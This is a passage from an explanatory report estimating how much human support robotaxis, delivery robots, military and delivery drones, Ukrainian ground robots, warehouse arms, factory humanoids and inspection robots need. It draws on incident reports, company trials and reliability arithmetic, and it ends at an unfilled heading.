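Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into closed construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company recalled its fleet to fix the problem. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July, first in Phoenix.

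The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

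California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who said that the construction-zone incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo said that the incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The company also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Rides on city streets continued.

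These incidents expose a weakness in remote assistance. A car requests advice only if its software recognises that something is unclear. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the car won't request help, however many agents are available. A low rate of requests can therefore mean either that a car is competent or that it is overconfident.

Fixing the fault also takes a different kind of human help, from engineers who work out why cars keep entering construction zones, change the software and test it. Their first attempt evidently didn't solve the problem. Because the cars share software, a good fix can improve thousands of them at once, which is a big advantage over training thousands of drivers. But an undetected fault is also in every car, and in this case people outside the fleet noticed it and took the cars off the freeways.

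### Rescue and depot work

Some problems require a person to go to the car. Waymo's Event Response Team coordinates towing, and Motional sends field staff to cars that remote advice cannot free. Tesla acknowledges in its letter that emergency workers may have to deal with a stopped robotaxi before company staff arrive. Emergency workers also need to contact the company quickly, which was difficult during the blackout.

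None of the seven letters gives the number of tows or visits by field staff. These rescues are probably much rarer than requests for advice, but each takes far more staff time. If a remote answer takes 30 seconds and a rescue takes two people an hour each, one rescue uses as much labour as 240 answers.

People also work daily to keep the cars fit for passengers. In its letter, Waymo lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, service specialists who get the cars ready, security guards and managers at its depots. It also says that the remote agents are a small part of the staff who support the fleet. Waymo had reason to stress these local jobs, because it was writing to a senator who was worried about work moving abroad, and it gives no head count for the depots.

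As a rough estimate, if each of 3,000 cars needs one hour of cleaning, charging, inspection and repair a day, the fleet would need 21,000 hours of labour a week, or 525 full-time workers. At 20 minutes per car, it would need 175 workers. Both figures are of the same order of magnitude as the roughly 300 people needed to staff the remote assistance desks.

Charging is the most urgent depot work. An electric car that drives 190 miles a day uses most of a typical battery in that time. If the depot workers left and nobody plugged the cars in, most of the fleet would stop within a day or two, however well the cars drove. Better driving software reduces the need for advisers, but the cars still need cleaning and new tyres. Total depot work could increase, because more cars would be on the road.

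### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots, such as those made by Starship and Serve Robotics, have an easier task than driverless cars. They are light and move at about walking pace, so their mistakes are less likely to hurt anyone. They can also usually stop where they are without blocking traffic, so they have less need for immediate help from a person. Epoch AI's review nevertheless put food delivery only at the pilot stage.

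If two robots need the same amount of human help per hour, the slower one costs more in wages per mile. Suppose a pavement robot travels at 4 miles per hour and needs a minute of help every mile. It would use four minutes of a person's time per hour, so one person could serve at most 15 robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. A car that averages 20 miles per hour and needs a minute of help every 5 miles would also use four minutes per hour, but it would cover five times the distance for the same wages.

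Claims about delivery robots' autonomy need the same care as robotaxi figures. A robot that makes ten half-hour deliveries a day might be described as "99% autonomous". If this means that it drives itself 99% of the time, a person controls it for three minutes a day, perhaps in a dozen short episodes. If it means that 99% of deliveries need no help, the robot needs somebody only once every ten days on average. An operator planning its staff would need to know which meaning applies, and would also want to know how often somebody had to go out and pick up a robot.

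Even a delivery without any remote help involves people at both ends. Usually, a worker puts the meal into the robot, and the customer opens the lid and takes it out. Robotaxi passengers load their own luggage and get in and out on their own. These machines have become good at travelling partly because people do the handling for them. A driverless van could bring a spare pump to a power station, but something else would have to unload and install it.

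## Drones and military robots: accidents, deliveries and losses in war

A drone, an aircraft with no pilot on board, has to keep working until it lands, so it can be wrecked by a fault that would only strand a robotaxi, which can park and wait if it loses contact with its advisers. Air forces record such accidents in detail, while delivery companies mostly publish totals of successful flights. The war in Ukraine adds evidence about how robots in the air and on the ground fare when an enemy is trying to destroy them.

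### Why an aircraft cannot simply stop

A drone with several propellers stays up by pushing air downwards, which takes energy even when it is going nowhere. The minimum power it needs to hover is

power = √(W³ / (2 × ρ × A))

where W is its weight in newtons, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area its propellers sweep. A 2-kilogram drone with four 25-centimetre propellers needs at least 125 watts, and roughly twice that in practice, so a 100-watt-hour battery lasts about 24 minutes. Doubling the weight without changing the propellers raises the power 2.8 times. Engineers therefore pay heavily for every spare motor or battery they add. A drone with wings needs less power and can glide if its engine fails, but it still has to find somewhere to land.

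Wind can use up the little energy a drone has left. Suppose a drone that flies at 15 metres per second visits a customer 3 kilometres away with a tailwind of 10 metres per second. It arrives in 2 minutes but takes 10 to fly back against the wind. In still air, the round trip would take less than 7 minutes.

Operators can program a drone to hover, return or land if it loses its radio link. Hovering drains the battery, and landing may leave the drone on a road or in a lake, where somebody has to fetch it.

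### Accident rates of large military drones

The US Air Force has tracked accidents among its large drones for decades. Crews on the ground fly these aircraft, often from another continent. The Air Force calls the worst accidents Class A mishaps. From 1994, these were accidents that destroyed an aircraft or did at least $1 million of damage. The Air Force raised the damage threshold to $2 million in about 2010.

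Early drones crashed often. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane. The table gives later rates for all Class A mishaps, including those that did not destroy the aircraft. The 2016 and 2023 rates come from Air Force Times.

| Aircraft and fiscal year | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Average flight time between mishaps |
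|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed, 2011 | 3.83 | 26,100 hours |
| Uncrewed, 2016 | 3.58 | 27,900 hours |
| Uncrewed, 2023 | 2.91 | 34,400 hours |
| Crewed, 2023 | 1.18 | 84,700 hours |

Drones therefore had about two and a half times as many serious accidents per hour as crewed aircraft in 2023. The crewed rate varies from year to year, and Air Force Times (2022) reported a rate of only 0.94 for 2021.

The improvement since 2011 could be due to chance, because the 2011 rate comes from just 13 mishaps and is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. The fall from the Predator's early loss rate is much less likely to be due to chance. Air Force analyst Greg Grigson credited better pilot training and changes to the airframes, which suggests that pilot error and weak designs had caused many of the early crashes. Two newer drones, the MQ-9 Reaper and the RQ-4 Global Hawk, had backup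 systems like those of crewed aircraft, and their overall mishap rates at the time were lower than the F-16 fighter's.

The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* gives a comparison more favorable to drones: 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours for three large drones, against more than 12 accidents for private and other general aviation. But the two figures measure different things, because an accident in a light aircraft can count even if it does far less than a million dollars of damage.

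Uncrewed aircraft still need a lot of people. A pilot and a sensor operator control each Reaper, crews relieve one another on long flights, and other people launch, land and repair the aircraft. In 2011 the Air Force said that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, many of whom analysed what its cameras recorded.

The accident register is reliable on wrecked aircraft, because an air force can't easily overlook the loss of a machine worth millions. But it is a poor guide to how long a drone would last without help, because it leaves out worn parts that mechanics replace before they can cause a Class A mishap. If a flight lasts 20 hours, 34,400 hours is about 1,700 flights, and a ground crew inspects and refuels the aircraft before each one.

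### Delivery drones

Zipline, which began by flying blood to clinics in Rwanda in 2016, has one of the largest records of any delivery fleet. In a May 2026 presentation, Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.3 million deliveries and 130 million miles of autonomous flight, with about 3,000 deliveries a day. These totals are probably about right, since regulators and customers see much of the activity.

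Zipline's safety claims are harder to interpret. The company has advertised 135 million miles "without a safety incident", while one of its fact sheets uses the narrower wording "without a serious injury". For the narrower claim, the rule of dividing by three gives at least 45 million miles between serious injuries. That is reassuring for people on the ground, but it is a weak measure of reliability, because the drones carry nobody and most that come down early will hit nobody. If one crash in 100 seriously injured someone, a company that had 100 crashes would still have a 37% chance of causing no serious injuries. The number of flights that ended anywhere other than planned would be a much better measure.

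Zipline says some of its aircraft have flown more than a million miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is nearly 17,000 hours, or about two years in the air. The airframes evidently last when people maintain them, but the mileage doesn't show how many motors and batteries the crews replaced.

Backup systems also help. *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, mentions a flight on which a second flight computer took over and saved the delivery. In the interview, Zipline's leaders say the drone is only 15% of the solution. Much of the rest is stock management, air traffic arrangements and engineering.

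Delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) need fewer pilots because one person supervises several aircraft. The number of supervisors per aircraft, like the number of remote advisers per robotaxi, leaves out the people who pack orders, load and inspect the drones, and collect any that land in the wrong place.

The human work of packing orders, loading drones and rescuing stranded ones will grow with the number of flights unless machines take it over. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber and Zipline are aiming for a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029, more than 300 times Zipline's daily total in May 2026. If packing and loading take two minutes per order, 3,000 deliveries a day require 100 hours of work, and a million require about 33,000 hours, or more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts. If one flight in 10,000 leaves a drone stranded, people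 would have to rescue about one drone every three days at 3,000 deliveries a day, and 100 drones a day at a million.

### Stations without staff

Some drones are kept in a weatherproof station that opens for take-off, closes after landing and recharges the battery. A company can use one to inspect a remote site every day without sending anyone there to launch the drone or plug it in. However, the station does not replace cracked propellers or worn batteries. If a battery lasts for 400 charges and the drone flies ten times a day, somebody has to replace the battery after 40 days.

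Manufacturers recommend how often to service these stations, but actual visits may be more or less frequent. Dated records of every visit, including unplanned ones, would be better evidence, but they are hard to find.

An armed ground robot that held a position in Ukraine for about six weeks in 2025 is one of the few with a reported interval between human interventions. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that it underwent maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. According to The Insider's *Robots in arms*, its operators brought it back every evening and sent it out again in the morning. The two accounts conflict, but neither describes the robot going more than two days at a time without human care during its six-week assignment.

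### Losses of flying drones in Ukraine

Ukraine uses up far more drones than any civilian fleet. Forces News reported an early estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month and that Russian electronic warfare was a leading cause. The Australian Army Research Centre puts average monthly consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000. Many of these drones carry explosives and destroy themselves when they work properly, so these figures don't measure how often drones fail.

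The share of drones that achieve something is more informative. Ukraine's commander-in-chief reported 105,200 drone hits in February (Pohorilov, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit over 105,000 Russian assets in February*) and 293,800 drone missions (Militarnyi, *Syrskyi*), a little over one hit for every three missions. Some missions were not attacks, so the success rate of attacks would be higher if both figures are correct. But an army at war has reason to exaggerate its hits.

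Far fewer drones get through strong defences. dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones* reports RUSI's finding that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-protected site, about 10 arrive.

Jamming drowns a drone's radio link in noise, so the pilot loses control or can no longer see through its camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation, which lets a drone carry on without the link, raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, an army uses nearly seven drones for each success, and at 75% it uses 1.3. Better software could therefore increase the number of successes as much as building five times as many drones.

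A manufacturer quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reported a similar improvement for one brigade, from 20% to 80%, but called the results preliminary. In the same article, Kate Bondar of CSIS suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

### Ground robots carrying supplies

Drones have made roads near the front so dangerous that the Ukrainian army now sends many supplies by ground robot. Most are small wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry food, water and ammunition forward and bring wounded soldiers back. *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counts 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports 31,398 for October, or about 1,000 a day.

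These counts show that the robots are useful, but they do not give a success rate. Farrell explains that units log each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment. A unit earns nothing when its robot gets stuck in a crater, and it has an incentive to record as many successes as it can.

Reports from individual units vary enormously:

- The Lowy Institute quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, because of Russian drones and rough ground.
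- Near the city of Pokrovsk, according to The Insider, a supply robot survived an average of two trips.
- One unit used a single robot for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, as the Lowy Institute also reports.

A robot that survives two trips on average has about a 50% chance of being lost on each. At that rate, only one robot in 262,000 would survive 18 trips, so the units must have faced very different conditions. People are also more likely to report a robot that lasted unusually long. A single loss rate for the whole front would therefore be of little use.

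Published loss counts are no more reliable. The Insider cites two websites that count only losses visible in photographs and videos. By 1 April 2026, they had recorded the loss of 207 Ukrainian ground robots and 71 Russian ones. But *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) relays a manufacturer's statement that a single brigade was losing two to five a day in late 2025. At that rate, the brigade alone would lose 207 robots in six to fifteen weeks, so the websites' counts must miss most losses.

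Ukraine's official counts of Russian ground robot losses also disagree. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) covers the year up to mid-September. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 4,000 by late November, yet the General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 was 3,213. The two counts may define a loss differently, since a robot hit by a drone might still work or be repairable.

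Military robots also fail for reasons other than enemy fire. A Ukrainian commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* says many models pass their trials and then fail on their first real mission. Wet soil clogs their wheels, electronics overheat and weak parts break on routes longer than those in the tests. Soldiers often have to modify the robots to make them work. About 150 models are in use, and the commander considers many of them unsuitable for the front.

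Watling and Reynolds based *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* on visits to several brigades and described it as "a series of field notes" rather than an academic study. Wartime accounts like this are most useful for learning what goes wrong, because soldiers who work with the machines every day have little reason to invent problems such as mud. The accounts are much less useful for estimating how often those problems occur.

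### The people who drive and repair them

Humans fully control the supply and evacuation robots in Ukraine remotely, although AI increasingly runs parts of other systems (Defense One, 2026). The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, according to Bidochko, who adds that each extra drone generally requires another operator. The 1% figure is one executive's guess, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

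If the missions in October 2026 lasted five hours each, like those of the robot that made 18 trips, they took about 157,000 hours in total. With one operator per robot, that would keep nearly 1,000 people driving full-time.

A lost signal can leave a ground robot stranded in the open. Poor wireless links also stopped the earlier rescue and military robots that Carlson and Murphy studied. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for the Modern War Institute that losing communication with the robot was the most common reason his team's missions failed. When that happened, the team leader had to approach the bomb on foot.

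Software now lets some flying drones complete a task after losing contact with their operators. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of this software began in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for some longer-range ones. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls this ability "task-level autonomy". A person still chooses the task, and the software handles part of it.

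At least one drone is probably an exception. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, because Ukrainian analysts found no parts in it that would let an operator control it. CSIS also reports that the V2U's use has caused civilian casualties, so its ability to work without an operator doesn't show that it works well.

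Robots also need people to repair them. The Modern War Institute describes workshops in Ukrainian brigades where ten to twelve people fix robots within hours and make some of the parts. Ground robots wear out faster than flying drones because of mud, rough ground and explosions. Rivero argues that without workshops close to the front, even the best ground robots become "disposable, one-shot systems", and units soon run out of them.

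Robots do help with recovery. The Insider reports that Ukraine's 93rd Brigade has fitted ground robots with towing gear and forks to bring back disabled robots and fallen drones, including some useful only for spare parts. This saves a soldier from making a dangerous trip. But a person still drives the recovery robot, and human mechanics do the repairs in a workshop.

### Expendable and durable machines

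Military robots can be useful even when most of them are lost. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots were destroyed trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive on a 64-kilometre journey. A success rate of one in seven would be unacceptable for a robotaxi, but here each failed attempt lost a machine instead of a rescue team.

Ordinary supply runs can also be worth the losses. Based on The Insider's prices, a ground robot costs roughly $10,000. If it lasts for two trips, each trip costs about $5,000, which an army may be willing to pay to keep a driver out of danger.

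This works only while new robots keep arriving. If losses and deliveries balance,

robots in service = deliveries per day × average life in days

According to the Modern War Institute, Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, or about 41 a day. Suppose an army receives 40 a day and each lasts 30 days on average, so that it has 1,200 in service. If deliveries stop and the army keeps losing the same share of its robots each day, about 440 will be left after 30 days and 60 after 90. If each robot instead lasted 300 days on average, four new robots a day would maintain the same 1,200, and nearly 890 would still be working 90 days after deliveries stopped.

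An army can therefore maintain a large fleet of machines that each last a few weeks. Such a fleet is reliable largely because of factories, supply lines and repair crews, and nearly all the people who do this work are out of sight when a robot reaches a trench alone.

Most of the losses near the front come from enemy fire, so they overstate how quickly robots would break down in a warehouse or power station that nobody was attacking. They are more relevant to a conflict in which people were attacking the robots. Even without attacks, mud, wear and lost signals would disable some robots, and people or other machines would have to replace them.

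## Humanoids, four-legged robots and picking arms at work

Robots that handle objects have their strongest commercial record in warehouses, largely because warehouses are among the most controlled places where robots work. There is less evidence about robots on assembly lines, and even less about robots in shops with customers.

### Arms in warehouses

Amazon's Vulcan is a stationary robotic arm that picks items from storage pods and stows them. It adjusts its grip to handle anything from a book to a bag of sweets. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor, apparently faster than a person. From interviews with roboticists, Epoch AI estimates that the reliability of robots like these in warehouses is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%.

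Raising the arms' success rate from 99% to 99.9% greatly reduces the number of people they need. Suppose an arm handles 300 items an hour and a person takes two minutes to sort out each failure. At 99%, the arm fails three times an hour and takes six minutes of that person's time, so one person can look after at most ten arms. At 99.9%, one person could look after up to 100.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Stow* (2025) describes an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric pods. People watched 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse and labelled the outcomes. They counted an attempt as a success only if the item went in correctly and nothing was damaged, and they labelled unproductive but harmless attempts separately. An unproductive attempt wastes a few seconds, whereas a person has to clean up a broken bottle. An engineer who cares about speed and one who cares about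 human interventions could therefore give different success rates for the same robot.

The robot did best when it put items straight into free space or on top of a stack. It did worse when it had to sweep other items aside first, because contact between objects is hard to control, as it was in laboratory tests. The observers also recorded problems that the robot might not have detected, such as items sticking out of a bin, which could cause trouble when the pod moves.

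These machines still need a lot of human help. Vulcan works in an area closed to people, can barely move from its spot and calls for help with items it can't handle. Stretch is autonomous only while it unloads, so an employee has to bring it to each container.

### Humanoids on production lines

A humanoid could in principle take over a workstation built for a person without the factory rebuilding it. So far, factories have given humanoids very simple jobs. According to IIoT World (2026), a trade publication that used AI tools to help compile its figures, every humanoid in commercial use does one to three fixed, repetitive tasks.

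At a factory in South Carolina owned by the parts maker Schaeffler, a humanoid called Digit carries 25-pound baskets of bearing components from a stamping press to an industrial washing machine. It works two four-hour shifts a day with a break to recharge. It works inside a Plexiglas cage, which protects people and keeps them out of its way. The employee who used to carry the baskets now does inspection work.

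Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids have operated for more than 65,000 hours in total for customers, but the company has not published the number of failures. With that number, this would be one of the best reliability records for any humanoid. The mean time between failures (MTBF) would be 1,000 hours if there had been 65 failures, but only 10 hours if there had been 6,500.

#### Figure at BMW

Figure AI tested its Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that at the time, a single robot was practising outside production hours. By April, Figure's robots were doing the same job during production,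 but still only one at a time.

The trial later grew substantially. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts over an 11-month deployment, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW Group confirms that the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars, but gives the period as ten months.

The robot had to load three parts in each cycle, and each cycle was supposed to take 84 seconds. At that pace, loading 90,000 parts would have taken 700 hours. The robot took 1,250 hours, an average of 150 seconds per cycle. This doesn't prove that the robot was slow, because it may have been waiting for the rest of the line for much of that time, but it does show that the robot wasn't working at full speed for all of its hours of operation.

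Figure AI wanted its robots to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human interventions in a shift. It does not give results for either target. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles at the required pace, so a robot that just met the 99% target would misload about four of them and would have to correct all four itself to avoid an intervention.

The company reports "minimal hardware failures", most often in the forearm, where motors, wiring and electronics share a small, hot space. It therefore removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of its next model, Figure 03. "Minimal" could mean 2 failures or 20, which would put the average time between hardware failures at 625 hours or 62 hours.

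#### Agibot's tablet line

In Nanchang, China, Agibot's G2 robots load tablet computers into test stations at a factory owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. A robot places each tablet in a test jig to within a millimetre, then puts it with the good or faulty units after the test. IIoT World reports a success rate above 99.9% and more than 140 hours of continuous operation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports a success rate of 100% for eight robots that ran around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026. Six days is 144 hours, so both accounts may well describe the same run.

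The two success rates measure different things, so they do not conflict. The 100% rate covers only telling good tablets from faulty ones, which may depend mostly on the test station the tablets have just come out of. The 99.9% rate covers loading and unloading, so it is the better guide to how well the robots handle objects.

At the reported 310 tablets an hour, 140 hours would produce about 43,000 tablets. A 99.9% success rate would mean about 43 failures, or one every three and a quarter hours. IIoT World also gives downtime of less than 4%, which could be nearly an hour a day. Neither account reports whether people dealt with the failures and stoppages. The run was therefore "continuous" roughly as a factory line is, with short interruptions and possibly technicians nearby.

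Setting up the line also took human work. According to the Shanghai government, the first workstation took about four months to go live, and later copies took one to two weeks each. That is much faster, but only for copies of the same workstation.

#### Xiaomi's nuts

Fitting nuts is closer to repair work than loading tablets is, and the published success rate is much lower. *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 16,000 Units in 2025* (Holm, 2026) describes results that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in March 2026. A humanoid in Xiaomi's Beijing car factory spent three hours threading self-tapping nuts onto magnetic pins without human control. It kept up with a line that produces a car every 76 seconds. Its "dual-side" success rate was 90.2%, which presumably means that it fitted the nuts on both sides in that share of cycles. If the two sides failed independently, the robot got each side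 right about 95% of the time.

An eight-hour shift has 379 operations at that pace:

failures per shift = (8 × 3,600 / 76) × (1 − 0.902) ≈ 37

That is one failure every 13 minutes. If a person took two minutes to correct each one, as Holm assumes, the corrections would take only about 74 minutes per shift. But the line allows only 76 seconds, so each failure would either hold up the line or be left for someone further along to fix. A person would need to stay near the robot all day, so Holm concludes that such a robot creates "a babysitting job" instead of replacing a worker.

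The three-hour run included only about 142 operations, so the robot's true success rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Xiaomi still deserves credit for publishing an unflattering figure, along with the length of the run and the pace of the line.

Holm wrote in April 2026 that no manufacturer had publicly shown a humanoid reaching 99% on a production line. Agibot's figure has since made that claim out of date, at least for loading tablets. But IIoT World still lists driving screws and inserting cables as skills in development, and a maintenance robot would need both.

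#### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots in November 2026. The company tested it with Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes the job as sorting loose metal brackets into containers. One AI model kept track of the workflow, while another controlled the arms and five-fingered hands.

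Taking parts from a jumbled bin is harder than taking them from a rack, because each part may lie at a different angle or under another one. The robots also had to pick the brackets in the order the line needed them, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report says Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran.

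A success rate is more precise when it comes from more attempts. A robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 has a measured success rate of 96%, but its true rate could be as low as 80%. If it succeeds 960 times out of 1,000, the true rate is almost certainly between 94% and 98%. It also matters whether 96% is the rate for single brackets or for whole containers. If a container needs ten brackets and the robot places each one correctly 96% of the time, it will fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake.

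Gasgoo and 凤凰网 both describe the trial as a proof of concept, and 96% would be a good result for that kind of trial. A factory would still need a higher figure before it could run the robots without supervision.

### Figure's 200-hour livestream

Most of these factory trials took place out of public view, but on 13 May 2026 Figure AI began broadcasting its Figure 03 humanoids sorting packages at its headquarters in San Jose, California. Human Progress, quoting the magazine Interesting Engineering, reports that the company was responding to an automation specialist's challenge to run the robots for eight hours. The company continued past eight hours and ended the run at 200.

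Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives a total of about 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds, which Adcock says is close to a human worker's pace. This is much faster than in the hour-long video that Epoch AI had reviewed earlier, where the company's robot was about four times slower than a person.

Three robots, named Bob, Frank and Gary, took turns at one position. Particle News reports that each worked for three to four hours on battery before another replaced it, which implies at least 50 changes over the whole run. Robots also walked off for maintenance when their software detected a problem. Because three robots shared the work, each had to be in working order only about a third of the time to keep the packages moving.

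The company reported no hardware failures during the run, but a robot that leaves for maintenance because it can't continue has failed in the usual sense, even if another replaces it within seconds. "No failures" may therefore describe the team's output better than the condition of any one robot. If there really were no failures in 200 hours of sorting, the T/3 rule would give a mean time between failures (MTBF) of at least about 67 hours.

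Viewers and experts noticed the robots pausing, moving slowly and placing some packages with the barcode facing the wrong way, according to Particle News. A barcode facing the wrong way doesn't stop the robot, but a scanner further along may miss it, and then somebody has to turn the package over. Even if the robots got 99% of packages right, they would have left about 2,500 for people to fix.

TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some viewers also doubted the robots were working alone. About 50 hours into the run, Adcock said in a television interview, "There's absolutely no teleoperation". Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* notes that the account of that interview did not include a failure rate or explain how the system dealt with jams.

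Even if Adcock's denial is correct and nobody was secretly controlling the robots, people may have carried out the maintenance when robots left the conveyor, and may have cleared packages away or brought new ones. The livestream is good evidence that a small group of humanoids can keep up one simple job for more than a week, but it doesn't show that they could have done so with nobody else in the building.

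### Four-legged robots on inspection rounds

Inspection robots work in bigger and less tidy places, but they mostly avoid touching anything. Companies use four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal to check industrial sites with stairs, pipes and raised thresholds. A person usually guides the robot around the site once and marks the points of interest. On later rounds, the robot follows the stored route, photographs gauges or measures temperatures at each point, and returns to its dock to recharge.

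A fixed route over a hard floor is much easier for ANYmal than dense forest, where it needed help every two and a half minutes. The best guide to how much easier is the trial of Spot at the JET fusion reactor. Spot did about half an hour of inspection rounds a day and needed one intervention per 3.25 hours of rounds, not counting minor interventions.

From this it is possible to estimate how many missions would need help. If interventions come at a constant rate and a mission lasts half an hour, then

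chance of a mission without help = exp(−0.5 / 3.25) ≈ 86%

One Spot doing one such round a day would need help about once a week. A fleet of 1,000 would need it about 150 times a day. A large fleet can therefore complete many missions and still need many people to help it. The share of missions completed without help is more informative than the total, as long as the operator also counts the missions that a person rescued halfway through. At JET, the worst failures all came from one faulty program, so a commercial version without that fault could do much better.

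A two-legged robot has done similar work in a drug factory. IIoT World describes a 14-week pilot in which one humanoid patrolled a cleanroom for 312 hours and monitored 47 pieces of equipment. It flagged 47 anomalies, and 43 of the resulting work orders proved justified. Fixed sensors found 21 anomalies. People entered the room 89% less often.

The robot spared people most of the inspection rounds, but it found a fault to investigate about every seven hours of patrol, and people had to do the repairs.

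### Six robots in a Shanghai shop

Agibot's convenience store test was the least controlled of these trials. The shop, in Shanghai's Xuhui district, stayed open, so customers moved things, got in the way and ordered what they liked. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) reports that six G2 robots started at 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026 and worked through the lunch rush, the evening peak and the night into the next morning, while the company broadcast the test live.

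Agibot vice-president Ren Guanghui said a shop is harder for robots than a factory because a robot restocking a shelf may block the place where customers collect orders, and one delay then holds up several deliveries. The company also invited inspectors to make the robots' work difficult. TechSpot reports that people asked the robots to tell sugary cola from sugar-free, put obstacles in their way and shook a container while a robot was trying to take food from it.

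The robots completed 1,730 tasks. The table gives the total for each one.

| Robot's job | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 greetings | Passed |
| Fetching and handing over orders | 369 orders | Passed |
| Making coffee | 147 cups | Passed |
| Serving hot food | 126 meals | Passed, but sometimes dropped corn cobs |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 rounds or restocks | Failed |
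| Clearing tables | 128 tables | Failed |

Nearly 40% of the tasks were greetings, which don't involve handling anything. The other five robots did 1,047 tasks in 24 hours, an average of one every seven minutes per robot. That rate depended on demand in the shop as well as the robots' speed, so it doesn't show how fast they could have worked.

The company judged that the restocking robot lacked initiative and could not match the shop's pace. A robot that never drops anything can still lack initiative. A shop worker has to notice that a shelf is getting empty and decide to fill it before a customer complains, while a robot on an assembly line starts when a part arrives.

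The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its planned route and wandered out of the shop. Full bins are a routine problem for cleaners. A person would change the bag or put the rubbish somewhere else, and a cautious robot would stop and ask for help. This robot kept moving without asking, like the Waymo cars that drove into closed construction zones. In a power station, a robot that strayed from its route could do far more damage than one that stopped.

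Ren said that Agibot tracked how often people took over from the robots, how long the robots took to recover from problems and how much of the time they were available. The totals the company announced after the run covered tasks, customers and viewers, but not human takeovers. TechSpot points out that the report of 24 hours' continuous operation did not specify whether any robot needed human help, maintenance or a break to charge. The test therefore shows that four of the robots could do useful work in a real shop for a day, but not how much of that time they worked without human help.

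### Why company trials are hard to compare

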